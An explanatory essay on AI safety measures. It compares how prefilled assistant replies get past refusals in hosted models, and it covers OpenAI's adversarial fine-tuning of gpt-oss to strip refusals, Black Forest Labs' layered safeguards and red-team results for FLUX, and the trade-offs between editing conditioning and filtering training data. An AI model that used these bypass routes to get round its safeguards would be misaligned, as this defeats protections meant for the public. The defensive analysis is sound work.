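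The low rates at the bottom of the table have more than one explanation. Li and colleagues sent the added text to OpenAI's models as an assistant message through the ordinary chat interface, and the service may have treated it as an earlier turn instead of the start of the new reply. Grok's provider used a separate safety check that returned errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 let users begin its reply, so its 3.5% rate is the best evidence that a hosted model can withstand such openings. However, the added text was short, and longer harmful openings usually overcame the previous version, Claude Sonnet 4.

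A provider can also withdraw the feature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not let users begin its reply. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the same of later models and explains that they follow instructions well enough that most uses of the feature, such as getting around needless refusals, are no longer necessary. By May 2026, the newest Opus models also rejected changes to the sampling settings, and in August Anthropic dropped its old text-completion interface from its Python library. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, such changes leave fewer inputs for a conditioning edit to cover, without changing the weights.

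### Weights that anyone can download

Someone who runs the weights controls everything in the table. For example, the sample code in *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs' model card for an open image model, has the user set the random seed, number of steps and guidance scale. All the earlier probes then apply, including inversion, steering with a classifier and generation with an empty prompt. The relearning tests also apply because the user can train the model further.

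When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it wrote that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. It still trained the models to refuse, which protects against misuse by people who use them as supplied. But its case for releasing them rested on what the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could do without refusals.

To estimate this, OpenAI trained the model as an attacker might. It used reinforcement learning to reward answers to unsafe requests, and trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It also taught the biology version to browse the web and trained it on data from human experts, so the test covered an attacker who could replace some of the knowledge that OpenAI's data filter had removed. An internal advisory group concluded that the model still did not reach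 the High capability level in the company's safety framework in either field. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models much more capable in hazardous biology. On most of its tests, at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. On a test of long written answers, the other models had neither web browsing nor hostile training, so they may have been more capable than their scores suggested. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that its release added little. But the standard compares a new model with existing ones, so if every developer used it, each could release a slightly more dangerous model than the last. The tests also measured what OpenAI could achieve in 2025, and the weights will remain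 available as training methods improve.

Companies that build on gpt-oss have to supply some of the protections that OpenAI's own services include. Written instructions alone may not be enough, because gpt-oss was worse than OpenAI's o4-mini at following a system message when the user's message conflicted with it.

### Layers of protection in an image model

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, offers hosted services and publishes weights. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company tries to prevent two kinds of illegal image: sexual pictures of real people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material.

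The company starts by filtering its training data, which edits the prior. It removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures and known abuse material, partly to stop a model from combining lawful features into an unlawful image. Several rounds of further training then suppress certain concepts for both text prompts and uploaded pictures. The company's hosted services filter for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. For its most capable open models, the company supplies filters, and its licences require people to use them. After release, it looks for misuse, asks websites to remove offending material and can ban users.

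Before releasing five FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test them with about 3,800 prompts. People judged the results, which showed that additional training had reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models. These figures are relative, so we can't tell from them how often attacks on the final models succeeded. Further tests suggested that standard filters could stop nearly all the remaining attacks.

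The attacks were requests, some with uploaded pictures, similar to what a user of a hosted service could try. The results are much weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would resist someone who changes the model. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it did not measure resistance to further training, though it expects its safeguards to make such training harder. It also acknowledges that it cannot withdraw every copy of a released model.

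The filters, too, depend on who runs the model. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, a page for one of the smaller open models, tells users to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. The model's Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use and does not require filters. Even a strict licence is only a legal deterrent to someone who intends to make illegal images.

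### The practical case for each kind of edit

A conditioning edit takes little compute and is easy to undo. Closed-form methods such as UCE need no training, and a developer who blocks too much can restore the old weights. Adding back a subject that was filtered out of the training data requires further training. A company can also keep the unedited model for approved users, such as medical researchers.

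Conditioning edits also tend to do less damage. In Lu and colleagues' tests, UCE preserved unrelated concepts much better than gradient ascent did. Guidance strengthens an edit like ESD but can partly undo an edit to the prior.

Keeping the underlying knowledge is sometimes an advantage. A chatbot that helps moderators identify extremist propaganda but refuses to write it needs a model that has learned what propaganda looks like. Rathi and Radford's word-filtered models, which lacked this kind of knowledge about medicine, had trouble telling its branches apart. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion also work only if the model has learned the unwanted content. This argument is weaker when a separate classifier can recognise the content. A company can publish an image generator that has learned little about explicit pictures and keep on its own servers a classifier that has learned a great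 deal about them.

The case for a prior edit depends on the people a conditioning edit fails to stop. Suppose a model receives a million ordinary requests for some harmful content, and 1,000 attempts through inputs that a conditioning edit would not cover. Without an edit, half of each group succeeds, producing 500,500 harmful outputs. A conditioning edit that cuts the success rate of ordinary requests to 1% leaves 10,500. A prior edit that cuts both groups' success rates to 1% leaves 10,010.

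Editing the prior prevents only 490 more outputs, but it reduces the number that reach the determined group from 500 to 10. If the content is an imitation of a living artist's style, preventing those 490 pictures probably doesn't justify making the model worse at everything else. If a single output could help someone cause many deaths, preventing those 490 matters more than preventing the other 490,000.

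The number of people determined to get around a conditioning edit who can do so depends on their access to the model. On a hosted service that takes only text, it may be close to zero, and the provider can watch for attempts. With public weights, one skilled person can retrain the model and share the result, which others can then use without any skill. Black Forest Labs asks hosting sites to take such models down, but copies can remain elsewhere.

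Editing the prior is also more useful when the content is precise knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. It helps much less when people can get the same information from a web search or a rival model, or when the model can rebuild the content from harmless parts.

Developers also have to choose early, because they can't filter a model's training data after training it, though they can add a conditioning edit at any time. If a developer starts with a hosted service and later publishes the weights, a conditioning edit that was sufficient on the service may no longer be enough, and switching to filtered data, which is more durable, would mean training a new model.
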